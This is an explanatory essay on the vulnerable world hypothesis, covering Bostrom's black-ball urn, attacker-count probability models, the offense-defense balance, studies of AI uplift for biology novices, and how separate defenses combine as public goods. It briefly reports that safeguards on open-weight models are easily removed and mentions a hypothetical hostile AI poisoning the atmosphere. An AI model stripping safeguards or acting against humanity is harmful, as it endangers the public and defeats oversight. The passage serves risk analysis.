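# One Attacker, Universal Defense: An Asymmetry in the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

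## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the problem of defense

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing, global governance or human motives change greatly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and first stated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but the worry is older. The EA Forum entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* cites a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

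Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy. Once a ball is drawn, nobody can put it back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. If that technology is easy enough to use, a single willing person can do terrible harm with it, while the obvious defenses have to reach nearly everyone.

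### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In the real history, the physicist Leo Szilard read on 12 September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

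Suppose a nuclear explosion had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret. He can ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but they will want a reason, and giving one would reveal the secret. So he goes to Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt of the danger. Roosevelt could ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories, but the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why, and some would work it out. Employees would reveal things by accident, spies would carry the secret abroad, and scientists in other countries would make the discovery on their own anyway.

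The alternative is to remove the ingredients. A government could not ban metal, but it could outlaw glass and seize batteries. Shards would remain in the landscape for years, though, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came. Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would start destroying cities. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people live without electricity or glass, among informers and police raids, and anyone caught with banned materials is likely to be executed on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build a bomb. The survivors still remember the method, and can use it again once they relearn how to make sheet glass.

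A ban fails if it silences all but one physicist, and confiscation fails if it misses one garage. This need for complete success is the feature of the story that matters most for defense, and it doesn't depend on the details of the politics.

The scenario is physically false because fissile material is scarce, which keeps cities safe from amateurs. Nobody in 1933 had grounds to count on that scarcity. The energy needed for a bomb would not have been a barrier. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000. An American B83 bomb, including development, costs about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

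### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's formulation is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely. The one exception is a civilization that has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is something close to the present world order, and it has three features:

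1. *Limited preventive policing.* States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security at stake.
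3. *Diverse motives.* Many actors, states as well as individuals, pursue money, power or comfort. A few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's use of "anarchic" covers both the absence of a world government and the failure of states to fully prevent what they forbid. Even well-run states, for example, still have murders. Societies can live with this degree of anarchy because a murderer ordinarily cannot kill everyone in a city.

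Bostrom also defines devastation precisely, as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (some 1.2 billion people at present) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for over a decade. That share of deaths is more than double the combined share of the population killed by the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom chose this threshold so that the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic changes involved in leaving the semi-anarchic default condition.

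Nielsen regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe take the same position in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021). Nielsen calls the rough converse the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses and grants that nobody can test either in the ordinary way, since both concern all possible future technologies. Expertise in existing technology may not help much. Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis and said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy's mistake is a reason to distrust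 confident denials of the hypothesis, though it is not evidence that black balls exist.

### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions in a single release, the world would plainly be vulnerable.

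A Type-1 technology therefore need not let one person end civilization. In "easy nukes", carrying hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities would be very hard for any one person. But hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating, and Bostrom expects a large enough population to include such people.

Bostrom describes three other types of vulnerability. In Type-2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as when a nuclear first strike would leave the victim unable to retaliate. In Type-2b, a great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a far worse version of global warming. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and its users cause the disaster by accident, for example through a physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter.

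The asymmetry between one attacker and universal defense is mainly a Type-1 problem. In "worse global warming", the harm requires many people, so the world can tolerate a few polluters who slip through. The dangerous actors in Type-2a are typically a handful of identifiable states with much to lose, so a treaty or a secure means of retaliation can change their incentives. Type-0 comes closer, since one experiment could be enough, and Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of Type-1, with zero ill-intentioned actors. But the experimenters don't want the disaster and would stop if they calculated the risk correctly. In Type-1, nobody can count on deterring members of the apocalyptic residual or identifying them beforehand. Bostrom and van der Merwe conclude that if the technology is destructive and easy enough, the world could not accept even one person evading surveillance, or even one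 state declining to watch its citizens.

### How a vulnerability opens and closes

A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method. In "easy nukes", it can close either when technology advances enough that people can, at reasonable cost, stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can produce the explosions any more. Regression is undesirable and might not even work, because finished bombs could outlast the factories that made them.

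That leaves protective technology, and Bostrom is cautious about it. Ideally it arrives before the weapon it guards against. If it arrives later, civilization has to rely on other countermeasures or luck in the meantime, and a month's difference in timing could matter where every month brings a significant risk. It may also never arrive. Bostrom suspects that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear weapons, in which case the world stays vulnerable permanently, barring regress.

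Bostrom ties the end of the vulnerable period to a level of technology that provides defense at "reasonable cost", but he does not say how many people must actually have the protection before the period is over. A vaccine can be cheap and still sit in a warehouse. When a defense works only where somebody has installed it, safety depends mostly on coverage, meaning the share of people, buildings or machines that the defense reaches.

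Nielsen gives defenses a larger role. He once thought the laws of physics and the general level of technology decided whether a cheap recipe for catastrophe exists. He now thinks it also depends on what else exists in the world. Fire is much easier to control in a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws, and whether a given molecule can set off a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. If he is right, no technology is a black ball on its own, and a good enough set of defenses, in place early enough, could make the hypothesis false.

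### Four routes to stabilization

Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from stabilization, which means changing the semi-anarchic default condition enough that the vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. Stabilization changes society and leaves the dangerous technology as usable as before. He considers four routes: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

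Bostrom expects little from a general restriction on technological development. It would require nearly ending invention worldwide, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives does little against the worst Type-1 cases, where one remaining person bent on destruction is enough. Narrower measures also have gaps. Other scientists can rediscover censored knowledge, the ingredients may already be everywhere (like glass), and punishment does not deter people who accept any consequence. Bostrom therefore turns to policing and global governance, which he thinks would together stabilize most vulnerabilities. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, he relies mainly on policing through universal surveillance, with global governance to compel unwilling states. He concedes that despots could use both, and he declines to judge whether they would be desirable on balance.

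Protective technology comes under restriction on this list, through differential technological development, a principle Bostrom first set out in 2002. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. It makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order can still change. Bostrom would have researchers work on outbreak monitoring or air filters rather than laser enrichment of uranium. In *Differential technology development*, Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues develop this into a principle for governments and research funders, citing the preferential advancement of low-emission technologies as a precedent.

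All of this assumes that somebody can tell dangerous technologies from protective ones in advance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as an essentially random draw from an urn and considers the danger only after a ball has been drawn. He would rather map the whole tree of possible technologies, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. The objection is a little unfair, since Bostrom himself adds that the balls have textures that hint at their color. The analogy also makes the mapping look easier than it is, because mechanics have seen many broken cars and nobody has comparable experience with black balls. A map that marked the black balls would also help people who wanted to use them, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Bostrom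 likewise notes that risk assessment can itself spread hazardous information.

Even with good foresight, the principle has limits. Bostrom says it offers no solution by itself where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Nielsen adds that much of safety is close to a public good, so markets undersupply it, and somebody has to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people.

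### Devastation and extinction

Bostrom also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, on which some level of technology leads by default to an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its potential. This is far worse than the death of 15 percent of the world's population. Under the criteria in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catastrophe is not existential if humans survive and keep, or can recover, enough civilizational capacity and meaningful human agency, even if the restored civilization differs from today's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament that defined "catastrophe" as the death of 10 percent of humanity, and suggests that such a loss would probably not change humanity's course permanently.

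The two versions require different defenses. Suppose a pathogen kills everyone without protection, and shelters protect perfectly. If the shelters hold 80 percent of humanity, a fifth of the world dies, which counts as devastation. If they hold 90 percent, the death toll falls below Bostrom's threshold, though the economic damage might still qualify. If they hold 1 percent, nearly everyone dies, but some 80 million people survive, and if they can rebuild, there is no existential catastrophe. One rich government could conceivably provide a refuge of that last size, or a smaller one, without anyone else's consent. The refuge would also have to keep its occupants safe after the attack and allow them to recover, because survivors of "easy nukes" would still know how to make the weapons, and a remnant that never recovered would also count as an existential catastrophe.

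A refuge does not protect the billions of people outside it, so the imbalance remains for devastation, which one actor can cause but which seems to require everyone to defend against. Bostrom mentions one way around this, a superpower dominant enough to impose stabilization on the rest of the world, which he says would already amount to a form of global governance. This political solution is alarming, and it leaves open whether technology alone could let one capable actor protect everyone, including people who install nothing and agree to nothing.

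## Why one destroyer can be enough

Suppose that N people are able to carry out a devastating attack, and that each of them has the same small chance p of doing so. Any one of them refrains with a chance of 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with a chance of (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small this comes very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so nearly everything depends on the product Np, the number of attacks to expect on average. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. With p at one in a million, the formula gives these results:

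| People able to attack | Attacks to expect | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% | practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | about 54% |

In the second row, only one capable person in a million is expected to attack, and an attack is still more likely than not.

The formula also needs a period of time. If p is one in a million per year, 100,000 capable people produce a 10 percent risk in the first year and a 63 percent risk over a decade. Nobody has measured p. Bostrom argues that people vary so much that in a large enough population somebody will want to cause the destruction, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. His argument makes it hard to believe that p is zero, but it doesn't help anyone decide between one in a million and one in a billion. At one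 in a billion, ten million capable people would produce a risk of only 1 percent a year.

### When attackers influence one another

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they read the same news, join the same movements and copy one another. Bostrom expects the idea of destroying a city to become far more prominent everywhere once somebody has done it.

Suppose a million people are capable of an attack and p still averages one in a million, but it is zero in quiet times and two in a million in troubled times, which are equally likely. The chance of at least one attack falls from 63 to 43 percent, because the attacks now cluster in troubled times. If a single attack is enough for devastation, this clustering makes the world somewhat safer than the formula suggests.

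If devastation takes hundreds of attacks, as with "easy nukes", assuming that attackers act independently understates the danger. Suppose a period brings 50 attacks on average and civilization can withstand anything under 200. Independent attackers would practically never reach 200. But if one period in ten brings 500 attacks and the other nine bring none, the average is still 50 and the chance of devastation in a given period is 10 percent. For a pathogen that needs releasing only once, the same assumption overstates the danger.

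### How many attackers devastation takes

This also explains the trade-off between ease and destructiveness. In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" and "moderately easy bio-doom" scenarios, a five-person team working for a year can build the weapon. Both scenarios have the same number of capable teams, and presumably the same share would go through with it. Ten successful teams in the first scenario would mean ten bombed cities, which would be horrific but far short of devastation in Bostrom's sense. In the second, the first team to release its pathogen is enough, and Bostrom expects civilization to last only a few years.

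Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to attack, would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. He outlines his reasoning, and the figures are easy to reconstruct.

Nobody knows how destructive a future black-ball technology would be. Bostrom thinks that if it lets an average person kill a million people, it is about as likely to let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, so it would take about 1,200 attackers who can each kill a million people, 120 who can each kill ten million, 12 who can each kill a hundred million, or one or two who can each kill a billion or more. His uncertainty about the required number is therefore spread roughly evenly across powers of ten.

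If the scale covers m powers of ten, the required number of attackers has a 1/m chance of falling in each. Halving the actual number moves it down the scale by log10(2), or about 0.3 of a power of ten. This prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the old number and the new one, which has a probability of about 0.3/m. Halving therefore lowers the probability of devastation by about 10 percentage points if the scale covers three powers of ten, and by about 5 if it covers six.

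These figures are percentage points of probability, and they equal Bostrom's percentages only if the residual was large enough to make devastation nearly certain beforehand. With a smaller residual, halving it reduces the risk by a larger proportion. If one attack is enough and the expected number of attacks is only 0.1, halving the residual roughly halves the risk, from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives therefore depends on the apocalyptic residual being large compared with the number of attackers needed to cause devastation. He makes an exception for the first few years of a technology that only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use, because closer screening of job applicants there could make a real difference.

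The same arithmetic applies to any defense that stops a fixed share of attackers. If devastation is nearly certain without the defense, stopping half of the attackers lowers the risk by the same 5 to 10 percentage points. Stopping 99 percent cuts their number by a factor of 100, which removes between a third and two thirds of the risk.

### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the at-least-one formula over time. His subject is the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in the galaxy are able to communicate across interstellar space, and he wants to know how long such a civilization lasts. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. The first use always succeeds.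 The chance that civilization survives for y years is then

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The time until this chance falls to one half is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos calls this time the LD50, after the pharmacological term for a dose that kills half of those who receive it.

With a thousand such actors, each with an annual chance of one in a thousand, half of all civilizations would be gone in about eight months. With 10,000 actors and a chance of one in ten million, the LD50 (the time by which half are gone) is 700 years, with a 1 percent risk in the first ten. If the number of actors grows by 1 percent a year, an LD50 of 600 years drops to about 190. Sotos imagines a future in which a million hospital employees engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer. Keeping the ten-year risk down to 1 percent would then require each employee's annual chance to be below one in a billion, which he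 suspects human nature may not allow.

Sotos's estimate of E for the present world is the weakest part. He searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and found about 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more papers. If 180,000 people could end civilization and each had a one in ten million chance of doing it in a given year, the LD50 would be about 39 years. But he defines E to include only people who can both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and he concedes that far fewer people are engineering organisms.

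Forecasters have given much lower estimates. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports a tournament that asked whether an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer was 4 percent among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and about 10 percent among experts. If all 180,000 authors were capable of causing such a catastrophe, the superforecasters' answer would imply that each has about a three in a billion chance of doing so each year. The forecasters more probably think that hardly any of the authors are capable of it.

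Sotos describes his figures as a best case for any given average of P, because variation in P lowers the odds of survival. This is true if P varies between people, since one person who is certain to attack rules out survival even if a million others never would. But uncertainty about a P that everyone shares raises the odds. An annual risk of 1 percent leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance of survival is 57 percent.

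The model represents defense through E, which falls when people develop protective technology and have it ready. Sotos doubts that E would fall to zero and stay there, for several reasons. Attackers can move from one method to the next, much as hackers keep a stock of undisclosed software flaws. If biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, civilization is exposed for a million years. Some attacks may be impossible to counter. An attack may not even have to be very lethal if it disrupts the industries that feed a crowded planet.

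Defenders must also do more than invent the countermeasure. Unless people are vaccinated in advance, defenders have to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses, and get them to everyone before the disease takes hold. Governments must decide to act in time, so an attacker could also target their decision-making.

The million-year figure assumes that each defense counters only one attack. A defense that worked against a whole class of pathogens would greatly shorten the series, and Sotos doesn't show that such defenses are impossible. His point about delivery also applies to them.

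### The unilateralist's curse

The at-least-one formula also applies to people who mean well. In "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines somebody who publishes the secret because they believe the ban is useless or that openness will do more good than harm. If twenty scientists know the secret, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing it is wise, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 64 percent. The most optimistic scientist effectively decides for all twenty, even if the other nineteen judge correctly.

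Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It differs from the problem of the apocalyptic residual because the people involved all want a good outcome but have misjudged. They can therefore agree beforehand that nobody publishes without the consent of most of the others. A conscientious scientist will keep to that agreement, but someone bent on destruction will not. The unilateralist's curse can still worsen the problem of the apocalyptic residual, since one well-meant publication could raise the number of people capable of an attack from twenty to millions.

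### Is destruction getting easier?

The formula is sound given its assumptions, but it gives alarming results only when N is large, and so far very few people have been able to do civilization-scale harm. The economist Robin Hanson, in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that this is changing. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as people often warn. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. This is less absurd than it sounds, given what an arsonist could do to a wooden city. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and found none. The deadliest weapons kill far more people than they used to, but they also cost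 more and need large support teams.

This is good evidence against a steady increase in vulnerability. It is weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis itself, which allows for centuries of harmless draws from the urn before a black ball. Still, a long record of invention without such a trend is a reason to think black balls are rare.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offense-defense balance, meaning the cost of an attack compared with the cost of preventing it, rarely changes even when technology does. The worldwide rate of deaths in war has risen and fallen over several centuries with no clear long-run trend. Genome sequencing has become about a million times cheaper with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. One possible explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. A state that invents a powerful weapon should expect its rivals to copy it, so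 it has good reason to look for a countermeasure.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024) is not reassured. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, he argues that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance because strong defenses can also make wars long and bloody, as in the First World War. He also argues that even a brief offensive advantage can do lasting harm, since a people conquered during it gains nothing when the balance recovers. He adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict on record killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several in each century since then have. One reader replied that modern wars involve more of the planet at once, which probably explains part of the increase.

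O'Keefe is mainly concerned with a hostile artificial intelligence (AI), which might not need protection from its own weapons. An AI could poison the atmosphere without harming itself, for example, because it does not breathe. A human attacker who does not expect to survive might not need protection either. If stability depends on attackers also wanting protection, the history of war between states is weak evidence about the apocalyptic residual.

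A different argument for stability is that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* considers drones worth $10,000 that can destroy an aircraft carrier worth $10 billion. The navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier. This is convincing for carriers, because the navy owns them and can see the drones coming. But a pathogen threatens billions of people who each bear a small part of the risk, and the first warning may be the outbreak itself.

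Experience may not help either. The Course Correct's *You Don’t Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* observes that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which is hardly an option when one mistake could be catastrophic. It also rejects the idea of a single offense-defense balance. How hard it is to stop a burglar and how hard it is to stop a pandemic are separate questions, and stability in one area is weak evidence of stability in the other.

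### Skills, teams and Aum Shinrikyo

The difficulty of the work is a more concrete reason to doubt that N is large. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the research itself rather than access to materials. Cutting-edge biology takes a wide range of specialist skills. Few people have all of them, so an attacker would normally need a team.

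If one person in a million is willing to take part in an attack, and the attack needs five particular specialists who decide independently, the chance that all five are willing is one in 10^30. The real chance is much higher, because people with extreme aims look for one another.

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, had money, leaders who wanted mass death, and recruits with scientific training. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed just over a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. Aum shows that a group can succeed at recruitment and still fail at the biology. It is only one case, though, and its members worked with the knowledge and equipment of thirty years ago.

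Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, makes a similar point in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). Information is only a small part of what an attacker needs. The attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at any stage. If there were five stages, each with even odds of success, about 3 percent of attempts would succeed. Ten expected attempts would then give a 27 percent chance of at least one success, instead of near certainty. But the protection is probably smaller than this, because a determined group can try again and someone who is good at one stage is likely to be good at the next.

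### Can AI replace the missing skills?

The most direct evidence on whether AI lowers the barrier is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

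The AI group was no more likely to complete the three core tasks, the study's main measure. Four of its 77 members did (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 in the other group (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69 percent compared with 55 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

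So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The results still make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that time.

For the at-least-one argument, the absolute numbers matter as much as the comparison. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. That is about six percent, which in a large population would be many people. But the results don't show that any of the nine could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and tested each task separately, and they warn against concluding that participants could carry out a whole project alone.

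The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts, whose median prediction for the AI group was 27 percent. They also asked about the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, deliberately or accidentally, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of that risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They would roughly double their estimate if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters evidently regard laboratory skill as an important barrier but not the only one.

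AI helps novices much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it on eight sets of biology problems. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, find across the research that AI mostly improves digital work, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. They expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information and help with problems. Organized groups can do more with the same help because they can combine it with the skills and equipment they already have.

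One common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by working in a laboratory. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, dispute how much protection this gives. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The accuracy of such advice improved from mid-2025 to 2026.

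If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date. Even with correct advice, a novice's experiment can fail, and no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with the models of 2026. But people may keep access to such models whatever a new trial finds. RAND evaluated several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them comparable to the leading systems. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy, and developers can't enforce safeguards on a model once they have released it this way.

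## How separate defensive efforts combine

If a single release of a pathogen can devastate civilization, the outcome depends on the most successful attacker, no matter how many others fail. Some defensive efforts combine in the same way, with one success protecting everyone, while others leave everyone exposed if any one of them fails.

Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. They used to assume that the total supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other possibilities. If n people make contributions x1 to xn, and X is the level of protection they all end up with, the three rules are:

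- *Sum:* X = x1 + x2 + … + xn
- *Weakest link:* X = min(x1, x2, …, xn)
- *Best shot:* X = max(x1, x2, …, xn)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian uses a city under attack to illustrate three ways defensive efforts can combine. If the strength of the city's wall depends on all the work that went into it, the builders' efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy gets in at the lowest point, only that point matters. This is a weakest-link defense, whose overall level equals that of its least protected part. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. This is a best-shot defense, whose overall level equals the largest single contribution.

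### Rules in between

Many real defenses are mixtures. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats keeping out foreign pests as a "weaker-link" good. A region gains from doing more than its neighbor, but each further increase helps less, presumably because a pest stopped at the port can still arrive from the neighbor.

One of the two common ways to describe such cases, used by Hirshleifer (1985) in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, is to rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each rank a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the weakest link. Weights that fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest give a result in between.

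The more general method is a formula that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use a version of it to cover the whole range:

X = (a1·x1^ρ + a2·x2^ρ + … + an·xn^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The a's are weights, and ρ (rho) controls how well one person's contribution can replace another's. With ρ = 1 and all weights equal to 1, the formula is the plain sum. X approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls toward minus infinity and the largest as ρ rises toward plus infinity. Values below 1 describe weaker-link goods, and values above 1 describe "better-shot" goods, where the largest contributions count for more. At ρ = 0 the formula is undefined, and a product replaces it. When ρ is negative, a single contribution of zero makes the total zero, even though the rule is less strict than the weakest-link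 rule.

### Five countries

Suppose five countries have protection scores between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Four of them score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.2. One of the four is the richest, and it can afford to raise either its own score or the weakest country's by 0.1. The plain sum rises from 3.8 to 3.9 in either case. Giving each country a weight of one fifth turns the sum into an average and keeps all the results on the same scale:

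| Rule | ρ | At the start | Richest goes from 0.9 to 1.0 | Weakest goes from 0.2 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | minus infinity | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weaker link | −1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Average | 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Better shot | 3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Best shot | plus infinity | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the richest country gains nothing by improving its own defenses. If it raised the weakest country to 0.9, the common level would also rise to 0.9, and further progress would require all five countries to improve. Under the best-shot rule, helping the weakest country is useless, and three of the four strong countries are redundant. The weaker-link row is closer to the weakest-link rule than it may look, because helping the weakest country there does about 18 times as much good as the same improvement at home.

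If each country's score is its chance of stopping an attack, the average of 76 percent is the chance that an attack on a randomly picked country fails. An attacker who is free to choose can target the weakest country, where the attack has only a 20 percent chance of failing.

### Who pays for protection

Under the weakest-link rule, a country has no reason to exceed the lowest level of defense among the others, since it would pay more and be no safer. It also has no reason to fall below the others, as long as they are at or below the level it would choose if it were defending itself alone, so it matches them. As Cornes and Hartley show, any common level between zero and the lowest level that any country would choose alone is an equilibrium, meaning that no country can gain by changing only its own contribution. Everyone would be better off in the highest equilibrium, but a country that expects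 the rest to do nothing does best by also doing nothing.

Suppose that four of the five countries would each choose a level of 0.9 on their own, and the fifth would choose 0.2. The equilibria then run from 0 to 0.2. The four stronger countries would not stay at 0.9, because protection above 0.2 would be wasted unless it were also useful for something else at home.

Hirshleifer expected people to end up at the highest equilibrium, and Varian gives a reason. If one country moves first and the others can see what it has done, it knows they will match its effort up to the lowest preferred level, so it has no reason to stop below that level. Cornes and Hartley are less confident, noting that experiments give this prediction only qualified support. They also find that weaker-link games have a single equilibrium, which does not usually approach the best one as the rule approaches a strict weakest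 link.

Secrecy weakens the combined defense further. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) considers countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them wherever the guard is weakest and may then strike any of the countries. Each country knows its own costs but not the others'. Since a partner with high costs may do very little, a country with lower costs contributes less than it would if it could count on being matched. Talking beforehand can solve this if countries can reveal their exact costs, which they then have reason to do honestly. If security concerns limit them to announcing whether their situation is favorable, honest announcements are no longer an equilibrium.

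Under the best-shot rule, the difficulty is that everyone would rather somebody else did the work. Varian's model allows a comparison with the other rules. Each agent (here, a country) receives a benefit v if the system works, and pays a cost c for each unit of effort x. Its expected payoff is

P(X)·v − c·x

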